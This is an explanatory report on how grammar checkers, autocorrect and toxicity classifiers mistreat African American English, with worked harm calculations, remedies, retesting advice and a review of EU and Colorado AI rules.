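That result does not rule out a small penalty. A penalty of 0.13 points per answer would take about 3 points off a 25-question assignment marked out of 100. Many of the converted answers still contained other AAVE features or typos, so the test did not compare AAVE with fully standard English. The interval is almost as wide as it would be for unrelated answers, which is surprising because the two versions differed by only a word or two. A properly paired analysis might give a more precise result.

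Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a prompt in which they listed the four features and instructed the model not to mark students down for them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the converted ones. But the new prompt also had a more lenient rubric, which no longer required a complete explanation for full marks, so we can't tell from the rise how much the instruction about AAVE helped.

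A narrower scoring task may avoid the problem. Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations*, tested a program that checked essays by 307 eighth-graders for six scientific ideas. The program did not penalise nonstandard grammar, although the study was not specifically about AAVE. The value of a correction therefore depends on who or what reads the text. It could matter a great deal to someone whose application goes through a prejudiced screening model, and hardly at all to a student whose science essay this program checks.

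### Whether a suggestion one can dismiss does any harm

One false positive from a toxicity classifier is usually worse than one from a grammar checker. If a classifier flags a harmless post, the platform may hide or delete it, and the author usually can't overrule the decision. A writer whose grammar checker wrongly underlines "be working" can ignore it and send the message anyway. But a person may post only occasionally and get many grammar suggestions every day, so the checker's errors may add up.

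When a toxicity classifier misses abuse, the victim is usually someone other than the author, whereas an error that a grammar checker misses mostly harms the writer, as a wrong correction does. This is a reason to give writers more say over how a grammar checker balances missed errors against wrong corrections.

One experiment gives some evidence that people can easily ignore suggestions. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Randomly chosen participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. They accepted only 12% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, and dismissed about two-thirds of the rest within half a second, nearly always by continuing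 to type.

Even so, the suggestions supplied an average of 53% of the text in the Indian participants' pieces and 42% in the Americans'. With suggestions, Indian and American writing also became more alike, and the Indian writers moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the Americans moved towards theirs, though both shifts were small. Descriptions of Diwali, for instance, lost details of worship and gained general remarks about family gatherings and happiness.

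Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to identify a writer's country. On the emails, its accuracy was 83% without suggestions and 60% with them. Always guessing "India" would have been right for about 55% of the people who received suggestions. These percentages are imprecise because each person wrote only one email. The researchers checked whether the suggestions had simply corrected the Indian writers' grammar, but errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

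The participants may have welcomed some of these changes, since the Indian writers finished 35% faster with suggestions. They were paid crowd workers who had to write at least 50 words per task, so they had less reason to protect their own wording than someone writing to a friend. The study did not include AAVE, but it shows that people can reject most suggestions and still end up writing in a different style.

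Autocorrect is harder to dismiss because it changes the text before the user can reject the change. A participant in the study by Basoah and colleagues said her phone kept making the same changes after she had tried to teach it her words. Undoing one change takes only a moment, but by the fiftieth the user may feel reminded that the phone was made for someone else.

The wording of a flag may also matter. Some participants objected to software that divides language into correct and incorrect, and one said that people assume AI is smarter than they are. Someone who assumes this might accept a bad correction, or keep the original but feel less sure of it. Basoah and colleagues did not compare labels. A toolmaker could do so by randomly showing writers either "Incorrect verb form" or "Standard English uses 'is' here", then recording which suggestions they accept and asking how confident they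 feel about their writing.

The argument that users can just ignore a wrong correction is least convincing in schools. A pupil may have to use the tool a teacher chose, may expect its suggestions to affect a grade, and may not know enough about AAVE to reject a false claim about it. One participant worried that children would come to think the AI's way of speaking was the only right one. The worry is reasonable, but all 13 participants were adults, so the study can't show whether this happens.

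### Giving errors different weights

The harm of a wrong suggestion has two parts. One is the nuisance or hurt of receiving it, which the writer suffers even after rejecting it. The other is the damage to the text, which happens only if the change stays:

expected harm = nuisance + chance the change stays × damage if it stays

Intrusiveness mainly affects the chance that a change stays. Evaluators can estimate that chance by having the tool record what consenting volunteers do with each suggestion, as Agarwal and colleagues did. To put values on nuisance and damage, evaluators could ask AAVE speakers, for example, how many mistaken underlines would be as bad as one unnoticed change of meaning.

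Corrections that change the meaning deserve a higher damage value, and even careful people make them. One student in the maths study wrote "no one can't pay no more than 12$", meaning nobody can pay more than $12. The researchers' standard English version, "any one can pay more than 12$", reversed the student's claim.

Suppose the nuisance of any wrong suggestion is 1, the damage from losing a dialect feature is 5, and the damage from a change of meaning is 20. Suppose also that wrong changes stay in the text 10% of the time when the tool underlines a word, 40% when it replaces the word automatically, and 60% when it rewrites the whole text. These invented values give the following weights:

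| Kind of tool | Change of dialect only | Change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Underlines | 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 |
| Replaces automatically | 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 | 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9 |
| Rewrites the whole text | 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 | 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 13 |

Suppose a grammar checker wrongly underlines 20 things in 100 messages, and two of those 20 suggestions would change the meaning. In the same messages, an autocorrect program makes eight wrong replacements, three of which change the meaning. The checker's total harm is 18 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 = 33, and autocorrect's is 5 × 3 + 3 × 9 = 42. Autocorrect does more harm even though it makes fewer than half as many errors. It would do less harm than the checker if writers caught more than about 71% of its wrong replacements instead of 60%.

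The setting can change any of these values. An evaluator might raise the nuisance value from 1 to 3 for a school, where pupils may take an underline as a judgement on how their families talk. A wrong underline that affected only dialect would then count as 3.5. If people say the tenth flag on the same name bothers them more than the first, later flags should also have a higher nuisance value.

#### When a flag is worth showing

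The cost of a missed correction is the chance that a reader penalises the writer, multiplied by what the writer would lose. If p is the chance that the writer wants standard English, M is the cost of missing a wanted correction and W is the harm of an unwanted one, a flag does more good than harm on average when:

p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + M)

Suppose a tool underlines "be working" and suggests a replacement that keeps the habitual meaning, so W, the harm of a wrong correction, is 1.5. In a job application, there might be a 10% chance that the reader would penalise the writer, and the loss might be 200 times as bad as one mistaken underline. M, the expected harm of a missed correction, is then 20, and the flag is worth showing if there is more than a 7% chance that the writer wants standard English. In a text to a friend, M might be only 0.1, and the chance would have to be above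 94%.

F0.5 can't capture this distinction because it favours precision over recall by the same amount in every setting. The calculation also shows why it is useful to ask writers what they want, since the tool then doesn't have to estimate p.

People will disagree about how much weight to give each kind of error. Someone who thinks that correcting AAVE reinforces prejudice would give unwanted flags more weight than someone who thinks that standard English gives people more opportunities. Evaluators can run the calculation with both sets of weights. If the same tool does less harm under both, the disagreement doesn't affect which tool to choose. Evaluators should also publish the unweighted counts, because a maker could otherwise choose weights that favor its product.

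As with error rates, evaluators should calculate the harm separately for each dialect, because total harm can fall even when every AAVE writer is worse off.

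## Reducing a gap and testing again

The easiest remedy for a gap is to keep every flag but change its message. Instead of "Incorrect verb form", the tool shows "Standard written English uses 'is' here". Habitual "be" needs a fuller message, such as "For a habit, standard English would use 'usually works'", because a writer who accepts "is working" loses the habitual meaning.

There is little evidence on how well this works. Writing Partners, an educational site, uses a prompt to instruct its AI tutor to present edits to AAVE as choices that depend on the audience, and to describe a dialect feature instead of labelling it "incorrect grammar". The site offers no test results with the prompt. The prompt also contradicts itself, because its opening lines require the tutor to answer in the writer's dialect and later lines rule out answering in AAVE.

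Before adding the new wording, the maker also has to work out which checks concern dialect, because "Standard written English uses 'with'" is the wrong message for a typo like "wiht". Rewording flags doesn't change how many there are, so the false-positive rate stays the same.

### A setting for variety or audience

A setting can change which flags appear. Navneet and colleagues recommend a "keep my phrasing" option for rewriting tools, and think tools should preserve a writer's variety by default. A grammar checker could let writers choose the setting for each document, so that a story keeps its dialogue and a cover letter gets a full check. If the setting applied to everything, someone who had switched it on for text messages might get no warnings on a job application.

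De Timmerman and colleagues object to a similar idea for chatbots because making AAVE speakers ask for suitable treatment puts the burden on the people the system already serves badly. That is a good argument against an option hidden deep in the menus. It has less force if the tool asks everyone the same question, such as "Should this document follow standard English throughout?" Some people will skip the question, so evaluators should test the default as well as the other settings.

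### Switching off particular rules

In the running example of 1,000 sentences per dialect, exempting the absent copula would cut the false-positive rate on AAVE from 30% to 16%. It could also lower recall on standard English, depending on who gets the exemption. Suppose 30 of the 160 slips the checker caught in standard English were a forgotten "is" or "are". Switching the rule off for everyone would lower recall from 80% to 65%, but exempting only documents whose writers asked to keep their dialect would leave it at 80%.

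The exemption should also follow AAVE grammar. The tool shouldn't flag "She happy", but "I know how happy she" is an error in AAVE too, so it should still flag a missing "is" at the end of a clause. Some cases will remain ambiguous. "He eat" could be AAVE or a typo, so a tool that never flags it will miss some typos.

A trained model has no rule to switch off, but its maker can filter the output. A small program could discard any suggestion that only adds "is" or "are" where AAVE allows a speaker to leave it out. The filter would not work when the tool rewrites a whole text, because the added verb may be part of a new sentence.

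### Requiring more confidence

Raising the confidence threshold requires no knowledge of dialect, but it removes correct flags along with incorrect ones. A higher threshold helps AAVE writers most if the tool is less confident about dialect features than about real errors. A model trained on thousands of learners' essays may be very confident that "She happy" needs a verb, so that flag could remain even after the threshold is raised.

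*Edit-level majority voting*, which three researchers in Japan proposed in May 2026, applies the same idea to language models:

1. The model corrects the same sentence eight times, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. A program compares each answer with the original and lists the separate edits.
3. It counts how many of the eight answers contain each edit.
4. It applies to the original only the edits that reach a chosen number of votes.

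*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* used development data to choose the number of votes an edit needed for each model and dataset. For website text, which contains few errors, an edit needed all eight votes with each of the three general-purpose models. With Llama-3.1-8B, precision on that text rose from 20% to 38%, while recall fell from 62% to 33%, so the tool made far fewer bad changes but missed about two-thirds of the errors. It also had to generate eight corrections for every sentence.

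The researchers did not test the method on AAVE. The closest they came was one sentence in which the model changed the British spelling "travelling" to "traveling". The method kept that edit at a threshold of four votes but rejected it at seven.

Voting removes changes that the model makes inconsistently, so it may miss a dialect correction that the model makes every time. Say the model corrects "I be working wiht kids" eight times. It changes "wiht" to "with" in every answer, but replaces "be working" with "work" in five and "am working" in three. With a threshold of six, only the spelling correction survives, as it should. But if all eight answers turn "She happy" into "She is happy", no threshold will remove the change. Voting might therefore protect habitual "be" better than the absent copula, because the model can correct habitual "be" in several ways but has one obvious correction for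 the absent copula.

### Instructing a model to preserve dialect

Makers of tools based on language models can change the prompt. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* tested an instruction to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase. On English learners' essays, the instruction raised GPT-5.4's precision from 58% to 70% but cut its recall from 51% to 31%. Giving a model many sentences at once also made it edit less. Qwen3-8B left 44% of sentences unchanged when given one at a time and 81% when given 120 together.

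Neither technique includes an instruction to accept AAVE. Some of the prompts listed 25 types of error the model could correct, including verb errors, which would allow it to "correct" habitual "be". A maker could add an instruction to leave that feature alone, but tuning the prompt might then remove the instruction. The researchers' tuning procedure kept a new instruction only if it improved the score on a set of learners' essays. If the references are in standard English, an instruction that protected AAVE could never raise the score, so the procedure would discard it.

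Asking a model to preserve a writer's voice has a limited effect. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined how models from three providers rewrote personal narratives, using 13 markers of style. Instructions to preserve voice shrank the changes by about a third but did not alter their direction. They reduced embellishment, such as longer sentences, more than they reduced the loss of contractions and first-person pronouns. If dialect features behave like contractions, asking a model to keep them will often fail.

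A tool can also keep a dialect feature but lose its meaning. Navneet and colleagues found that when they prompted one model to preserve regional expressions, it removed fewer markers outright, but "false preservation", in which the form stays but its social meaning is lost, rose from 8% to 23%. Their table illustrates this with "Kindly do X", which is identical before and after, so it is hard to see what was lost. An AAVE example would be clearer. If a tool changed "He be working Saturdays" to "He be working this Saturday", the sentence would keep the "be" but no longer describe a habit.

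They had more success choosing among outputs. The system produced five rewrites and picked the one that best balanced keeping the meaning and keeping the markers, which reduced erasure by 31%. A maker could do this for AAVE with a list of dialect features, though the method would not account for features missing from the list.

### Retraining

Retraining changes the tool most, and the result depends heavily on the choice of examples. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* describes a simple way to make a model more cautious. For each training pair, the researchers added a second pair with the corrected sentence as both input and answer, so the model trained on more text that needed no change. Precision rose from 69% to 71%, and recall fell from 57% to 53%. The same method could teach a model to leave correct AAVE alone, if the maker added AAVE sentences that AAVE speakers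 had approved.

Such examples would not teach the model to fix a typo in an AAVE sentence, which requires pairs such as "I be working wiht kids" and "I be working with kids". In *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023), the Grammarly researchers Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin built pairs like this for singular "they", another form that grammar tools often "correct". They first tested three correction systems on matched texts. Swapping masculine and feminine words changed the systems' F0.5 scores by less than one point, but switching to singular "they" lowered them by 6 to 10 points. One kind of bad correction turned "They are a linguist" into "They are linguists".

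The researchers suspected that the systems had seen too few examples of singular "they". They took existing training pairs, changed "he" or "she" to "they" in the corrected sentence, and made the same change in the uncorrected one. They discarded any pair whose two versions did not match up, because a mismatch could have taught the model a new error. Training on the new pairs reduced the bias and left overall quality about the same.

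AAVE is also rare in training text, so the approach is promising. But Lund and colleagues wanted their systems to accept singular "they" as widely as possible, while an AAVE speaker may want "be working" left alone in a message and changed in a job application. A model that has learned always to accept it can't do both, so the training examples would need to include the writer's choice of setting, with different answers for each.

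#### Teaching a classifier to ignore dialect

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried a different kind of retraining, in which they trained two programs against each other. The first turned each tweet into a set of numbers and used them to predict whether the tweet was abusive. The second used the same numbers to predict whether the tweet was in AAVE. The first program learned to produce numbers that still let it detect abuse but left the second program's predictions no better than chance, so that its own predictions of abuse would depend less on dialect.

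On the abusive-language dataset, the share of non-abusive AAVE tweets that the classifier called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. On the offensive-language dataset, the corresponding rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but that test set had only 49 AAVE tweets that annotators had not labelled toxic, so the rise is about two tweets. Xia and colleagues gave false-positive rates only for AAVE, so their results don't show how much the gap with other tweets changed.

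Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) later tested a similar method in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. It discourages a classifier from relying on dialect, but it lowered the false-positive rate on AAVE tweets only from 16.8% to 16.1%. Correcting the training labels worked better. The researchers used GPT-3 to translate AAVE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. They relabelled 954 of 8,260 tweets this way, and the false-positive rate fell to 12.7%.

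Zhou and colleagues warn against using this automatic relabelling in real products, since GPT-3 had probably seen little AAVE. Three of them checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. It would be better to have AAVE speakers correct the labels. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2020) likewise found that the success of simple methods depended heavily on how researchers had built the training data.

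Ignoring dialect is also the wrong goal for a grammar checker. A checker that could not recognise AAVE could not tell whether "She happy" was AAVE or a learner's mistake, and would probably add "is" in both cases.

### How Grammarly reduced gender bias in autocorrect

Grammarly's *Earnings for earrings*, last updated in March 2022, describes how the company measured and repaired a difference between genders, rather than dialects, in an autocorrect feature. Its staff wrote templates such as "It's [pronoun] [noun]" and filled them with misspellings from a list of about 70,000, chosen because each had several plausible corrections. They checked whether the correction changed with the pronoun. In one case, "booke" became "book" after "his" and "bloke" after "her".

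The result differed between male and female pronouns in 7% of cases. Some of these errors came from ordinary bugs, and others from the system having too little information about which keys are close together. Fixing both problems cut the bias by a factor of about ten and also improved accuracy. The team then added gender-swapped sentences to the training data, made the system check each gender before choosing a correction, and repaired the way it classified pronouns. In total, the bias fell by 98%, which would leave different results for male and female pronouns in about 0.14% of the test cases.

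These figures come from words chosen to be difficult, so they don't show how often users saw a biased correction. The test also measured consistency, not accuracy. The system changed "tsate" to "state" after both "Let him" and "Let her", which counted as unbiased even though the writer could have meant "taste".

Even so, the design could be used to compare dialects. An evaluator could put the same typo in "She be baking breda" and "She usually bakes breda" and see whether autocorrect produces "bread" in both. The evaluator wouldn't have to decide which grammar is correct, because "breda" is a mistake in either dialect. A separate test would have to check whether the tool changes "be baking".

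### The trap of silencing every flag

Grammarly's account mentions an easier fix, which was to stop offering corrections whenever a pronoun was present. This would have improved the bias score at the expense of the feature's usefulness. The same shortcut for AAVE would do far more damage, as the running example shows:

| Version of the checker | False-positive rate, AAVE | Recall, AAVE | False-positive rate, standard English | Recall, standard English |
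|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 75% | 5% | 80% |
| Absent-copula rule off for everyone | 16% | 75% | 5% | 65% |
| Absent-copula rule off only for AAVE writers who asked | 16% | 75% | 5% | 80% |
| All flags off on AAVE text | 0% | 0% | 5% | 80% |

The third row assumes that all the AAVE writers in the test asked for the exemption. The two middle rows also assume that the rule had caught no real slips in the AAVE text and caused no false positives in the standard English text.

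Turning off every flag on AAVE text removes 240 wrong flags and brings the false-positive rate on AAVE below the rate on standard English. But the checker also misses all 200 real slips, when it used to catch 150 of them. Someone who writes "I be working wiht kids" gets no flag on "wiht". A maker who published only the false-positive rate could present this as a complete success.

### The risks of detecting dialect automatically

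To silence flags on AAVE text, or to apply an exemption without asking, a tool has to guess the dialect. Even a fairly good detector could be wrong about many of the messages it labels as AAVE. Suppose that 2% of messages contain AAVE, and that the detector recognises 95% of those but also mislabels 5% of the rest. In 10,000 messages, it will label 190 correctly as AAVE and 490 wrongly, so about 72% of the messages it labels as AAVE will not contain it.

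Some features are especially hard to detect. De Timmerman and colleagues asked models to find verbs without the third-person "-s", as in "when he come down here". Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini were right about fewer than a quarter of the excerpts they picked out. A classifier that other researchers built for this task missed more than half of the excerpts with that feature. AAVE writers the detector misses keep getting the old flags, and standard English writers it mislabels may stop getting useful ones.

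The harm from a wrong guess about a writer's dialect depends on what the tool does with the guess. Dunlap and McCoy point out that AAVE shares features with other dialects, such as Southern American English. If a tool only stops flagging "I don't have none", a white Southerner who writes it may benefit too. If the tool labels that person an AAVE speaker and starts suggesting slang, the mistake is much worse. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which models told to imitate a user's variety gave responses that showed poorer comprehension of the message and more stereotyping.

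A stored dialect label would also let others guess a user's race. A tool can avoid most of these risks by responding to dialect features in the text instead of classifying the writer. It can prompt the user once per document to choose whether to keep forms such as "be working", then save the answer with the document instead of in a user profile.

### What a retest must include

The retest needs fresh text by new writers, because a repair can fit the old test too closely. Zhou and colleagues trained one classifier on only the hardest-to-learn third of their tweets. On test tweets from the same dataset, its false-positive rate on AAVE was 13.7%, compared with 16.8% for the original classifier. The improvement almost disappeared when they ran both on tweets by people who had stated their race. The original flagged Black authors' tweets 5.4 percentage points more often than white authors', and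 the new one 5.3 points more often. However, these tweets had no toxicity labels, and many were probably not in AAVE.

Evaluators should run the old version on the new text too, because the new sentences may be easier. Suppose the false-positive rate on AAVE was 30% in the first test and the repaired checker's rate is 20% on the new text. If the old version's rate on the new text is 24%, the repair accounts for 4 points of the 10-point drop and the easier sentences account for the other 6. The maker should also keep the new text away from the people adjusting the tool. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used separate sets of tweets to build its repair, choose the repair's strength and measure the final result.

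The retest should report false positives and missed slips for both dialects, broken down by feature, along with any changes of meaning. Results for standard English can reveal side effects, but these vary between models, so testing one model may not reveal a problem in another. When the same researchers fine-tuned six models to continue text in the dialect it was written in, Phi-3's perplexity on standard English, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, rose by about 12%, while the increase was under 3% for each of the other five.

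A tool that passes a retest may still fail in a later version. Grammarly found that seemingly unrelated changes to its code or training sometimes moved the gender-bias score sharply in either direction, so a maker should repeat the dialect test before each release.

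## How much reporting by dialect to require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor Colorado's new law on automated decisions requires the maker of an ordinary grammar checker to test it by dialect. Both laws cover some software that grades students or scores job applicants' writing, but their requirements for it had not taken effect as of early December 2026.

Anyone who wants to require more can choose from four duties for tool makers: testing internally, publishing the results, keeping the gap between dialects below a limit, or letting outsiders test. These duties differ in cost and in how much people must agree on what counts as a wrong suggestion.

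### Four duties and who could impose them

A maker required to test internally must measure error rates by dialect before each release and keep the results. It can use whichever reference standard helps its engineers find problems, so the dispute over standard English hardly matters. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the test was good or whether the maker acted on the results.

Publishing the results lets buyers compare products if the makers tested them on similar text and against the same reference standard. Otherwise, a tool may have the best figures only because its test was the easiest.

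A limit on the gap needs the most agreement, because the choice of reference standard can determine whether a checker passes. Suppose a law capped the difference in false-positive rates at 10 percentage points. The checker in the running example wrongly flagged 5% of clean standard English sentences and 30% of clean AAVE ones, so it would fail with a gap of 25 points. If evaluators judged the AAVE sentences by standard English, the AAVE rate would be 13%, and the checker would pass with a gap of 8 points.

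A limit also needs stronger evidence. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible problems, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis carefully enough to support a firm conclusion. They consider most well-known evaluations by group exploratory. An exploratory result is a good reason to question a product's maker, but banning the product on that evidence alone would be hard to justify.

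A duty to let outsiders test would require makers to let researchers run thousands of sentences through the current version and publish what they find. Barocas and colleagues point out that outsiders' results may be more credible because the testers are independent, but that a maker's own staff can more easily find the cause of a gap because they know how the parts of the system fit together. Outside tests can therefore check internal ones but not replace them.

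Legislators could impose any of these duties on every maker in their territory. A school district could impose them only on its suppliers, through contracts, but it knows what it wants the software to judge. It can tell the maker of an essay scorer which marks should depend on standard English and which shouldn't. No one can do the same for a phone keyboard, because it usually comes with the phone.

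Professional associations can set expectations but usually can't enforce them. When English teachers in the United States objected to the SAT's usage section in 1974, they could only ask the publishers to remove it. English teachers today could still agree on a test method for others to adopt.

Makers could adopt all four duties voluntarily. However, Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report on AI content moderation, objects that letting companies fix bias themselves also lets them decide what counts as discrimination. The maker of a writing tool could likewise choose the reference standard that made its product look best.

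### What the law requires now

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the maker of such a system to give the organisation using it instructions that state, where appropriate, how well it performs for the specific groups it is meant for. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for these groups in the technical documentation, which the maker prepares for authorities to check compliance. Neither provision mentions dialect or sets a maximum gap between groups. A maker could treat speakers of a dialect as one of the groups, but a test for schools in Germany would be more likely to cover varieties of German than AAVE.

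The Act lists the high-risk uses, and writing tools are not among them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. In education, software is high-risk if it grades work that counts towards a final result, while software that gives students feedback as they learn is not. A language-learning app that corrects the mistakes of people who chose to use it is also not high-risk, unless the app leads to a recognised qualification.

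One of the draft's high-risk examples in recruitment is a system that scores applicants' written answers on "linguistic and substantive criteria" and ranks them for interview. Such a system could score an applicant lower for writing in AAVE, even if the content of the answer was excellent.

The draft also exempts some software that would otherwise be high-risk, including software that only refines work a person has finished. One example is a program that checks a teacher's exam for grammar and ambiguous wording. But the European Commission treats connected systems as one if their combined output influences a decision about a person. A grammar checker whose error count fed into an automatic essay grade would therefore be part of a high-risk system.

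An employer could also run cover letters through an ordinary checker and reject the ones with the most flags. This could hurt AAVE writers, whose letters can get more flags even when they have no more typing slips. The checker's maker would probably have no new duties, because classification depends on the use the maker intended, although the employer might take on those duties by changing the software's purpose.

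These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as essay scorers, and to August 2028 for AI built into other regulated products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* confirms. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The guidelines are not final either, and searches in late 2026 found only the May draft. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they won't be binding, but national authorities are expected to follow them.

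The same regulation allows makers of AI systems that are not high-risk to use sensitive personal data, which in EU law includes racial or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only in exceptional cases, where it is strictly necessary and with safeguards. The maker of a grammar checker could rely on this permission, but would rarely need it to test the tool on sentences from consenting volunteers.

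#### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the new one drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law also drops the requirement for impact assessments.

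Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as employment, education, housing and lending. It explicitly excludes "spell-checking" but doesn't mention grammar checking. The law still wouldn't cover a grammar checker that people run on their own writing, because the checker makes no decision about them.

Makers of covered technology must tell their customers what it is intended for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are and how to use it. The list does not include error rates by group. A maker might have to disclose a large dialect gap as a known limitation, but only if it had tested for one. The rule could therefore discourage testing, which is a reason to pair any duty to disclose with a duty to test.

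A person who loses out because of a covered decision can ask for a human review, where that is commercially reasonable. The review may help an applicant whose score was too low. But applicants see only their own results, so they are unlikely to discover that the software marks AAVE down in general.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says this depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it. Other states may have different rules, so a maker that sells nationally can't rely on Colorado's exclusions everywhere.

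The table applies both laws to four uses of software. The EU column follows the draft guidelines.

| Use | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks the grammar of their own email | Not high-risk | Not covered |
| An app corrects a learner's English, with no qualification at stake | Not high-risk | Not covered |
| Software grades essays that count towards a final mark | High-risk | Covered if the grade materially influences access to an educational opportunity |
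| Software scores job applicants' written answers | High-risk | Covered if the score materially influences who gets the job |

#### The NIST framework

NIST publishes a voluntary framework for companies to manage AI risks. Wisniak quotes its 2024 document on generative AI, which warns that a language model may perform worse for "certain dialects". The document adds that people may wrongly trust a system to work equally well for everyone, and that the groups it serves badly could end up worse off than with no system.

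That description fits a rewriting tool that turns "He be working" into "He is working". The tool's maker could cite the NIST document as a reason to test by dialect, and a school district could require the maker to follow it as part of a contract.

### Model cards and what makers publish

The best-known voluntary format for reporting is the model card, a short document in which developers say what a model is for, how they tested it and where it performs badly. A card can include separate results for different groups. Barocas and colleagues wrote in 2021 that few of the well-known evaluations by group came from the systems' makers, perhaps because makers don't usually disclose their evaluations. They thought this might change if model cards became more common.

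A writer would learn fairly little from a card for the underlying model. The finished tool may add written rules, a confidence threshold and a filter, and each affects whether a flag on "be working" reaches the screen. Two companies' checkers could use the same model and share its card but have very different false-positive rates. Makers would need to write the card for the whole tool, with its default settings.

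Searches found no published false-positive rate by dialect for a commercial grammar checker, but Grammarly's account of gender bias in its autocorrect is a useful model for reporting one. The company published its test design and results without releasing its code. A similar page about dialect would give readers much more information than the company's general statement about fairness evaluations.

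### The case for a duty

The running example showed that an overall error rate can hide a large gap between dialects and give the maker little reason to close it. A maker that has to look at the two rates separately will at least know about the gap, even if it doesn't close it.

Someone who gets ten wrong flags in an email can't tell that a colleague who wrote the same email in standard English would have got five. The tool may also not show that its advice depends on a choice of dialect. *AI Will Empower Non-Native English Writers to Master "Standard Academic English"* (Gruber, 2026), which argues against the idea in its title, cites research that Grammarly presents every suggestion as the only correct way to write. Gruber adds that people who learned English later in life may not notice when a tool over-corrects them.

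Outsiders' lack of access is a good argument for regulating some products and a weak one for others. Barocas and colleagues note that outsiders can usually only feed text into a system and look at the output, and that some systems have no output the public can see. An essay scorer sold only to schools may be one of these. But anyone can paste sentences into a free grammar checker, so the lack of published tests is probably due more to a shortage of good test text and of money to produce it.

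Gruber also argues that companies lack the economic and political incentives to deal with language bias. That is plausible, since AAVE makes up a small share of most tools' text, but the chapter offers no evidence about how companies decide what to fix. Grammarly's work on gender suggests that some companies address bias without being required to report it.

Publishing error gaps can give companies an incentive they lacked to narrow them. The companies in the Gender Shades study narrowed the gaps it had exposed. According to Barocas and colleagues, one of the three later gave up face-analysis products and another stopped offering face recognition to US police departments. A story about wrongly underlined verbs would attract less attention, but it might still matter to a school board choosing between two products.

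### Objections and replies

#### There is no agreed reference standard

Critics of a duty to report errors by dialect can point out that the false-positive rate on AAVE depends on whether the person judging counts the dialect's features as errors. Writing teachers have argued about that for fifty years, and a law that required a single figure would favor one side.

Makers can avoid this by reporting both figures and counting changes of dialect separately. A limit could reasonably apply to changes of meaning and missed typos, which are mistakes under every standard, but a limit on the overall gap would still require someone to choose a standard.

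#### Good test text is scarce

No existing collection has enough emails and essays by AAVE speakers. If reporting were required now, makers would be pushed to test their tools on tweets or on sentences converted to AAVE by software, and the results might be a poor measure of how the tools handle real AAVE.

A shared test set would solve much of this problem. NIST has tested companies' face-recognition systems for decades, using the same images for each, although it didn't publish its own study of error rates by race, sex and age until 2019. A public body could do the same for writing tools and keep some of the sentences secret so makers couldn't tune their products to the test.

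The cost need not be very high. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 5% from one of 8% takes about 1,320 sentences per dialect. If writing and labelling each pair of sentences took ten minutes of paid work in total, at $40 an hour, 1,320 pairs would cost $8,800, plus recruitment and management. If twenty toolmakers shared the $8,800, each would pay $440.

#### There are too many dialects

Multi-VALUE alone covers 50 varieties of English, and a tool may support dozens of other languages. The 50 varieties would cost $440,000 at $8,800 each. Wisniak also doubts that online platforms could ever properly define the relevant groups and biases for every language and country.

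A rule can start with a few dialects, chosen by how many people write them and how strong the evidence of unequal treatment is. AAVE would qualify on both counts in the United States. Reporting errors by dialect feature would also help speakers of other dialects that share features with AAVE. Speakers of small dialects would have to wait for coverage, which is unfair, but testing no dialects would not help them either.

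#### Small makers could not afford it

A company with millions of subscribers can afford a dialect test, but a volunteer project might drop a feature or close instead, which would leave AAVE writers with fewer alternatives to the large companies' tools.

The EU has faced the same objection to its technical documentation requirements, and now lets small and mid-sized companies use a simplified form. A shorter form reduces paperwork but not testing, so the shared test set would help small makers more. Legislators could also exempt tools with few users, unless those tools affect grades or hiring.

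#### The stakes are lower than in moderation

Most writers can ignore a wrong underline, which is a good reason not to treat every writing tool like a toxicity classifier. This reason is weaker for autocorrect and for school software that pupils have to use. A rule could allow for these differences, as the earlier harm weights do.

#### Makers could pass by silencing flags

A maker could get a false-positive rate of zero on AAVE by turning the checker off for that dialect, but a report that also gives recall would reveal this. Outside testers could look for subtler tricks, such as relabelling grammar flags as tone advice.

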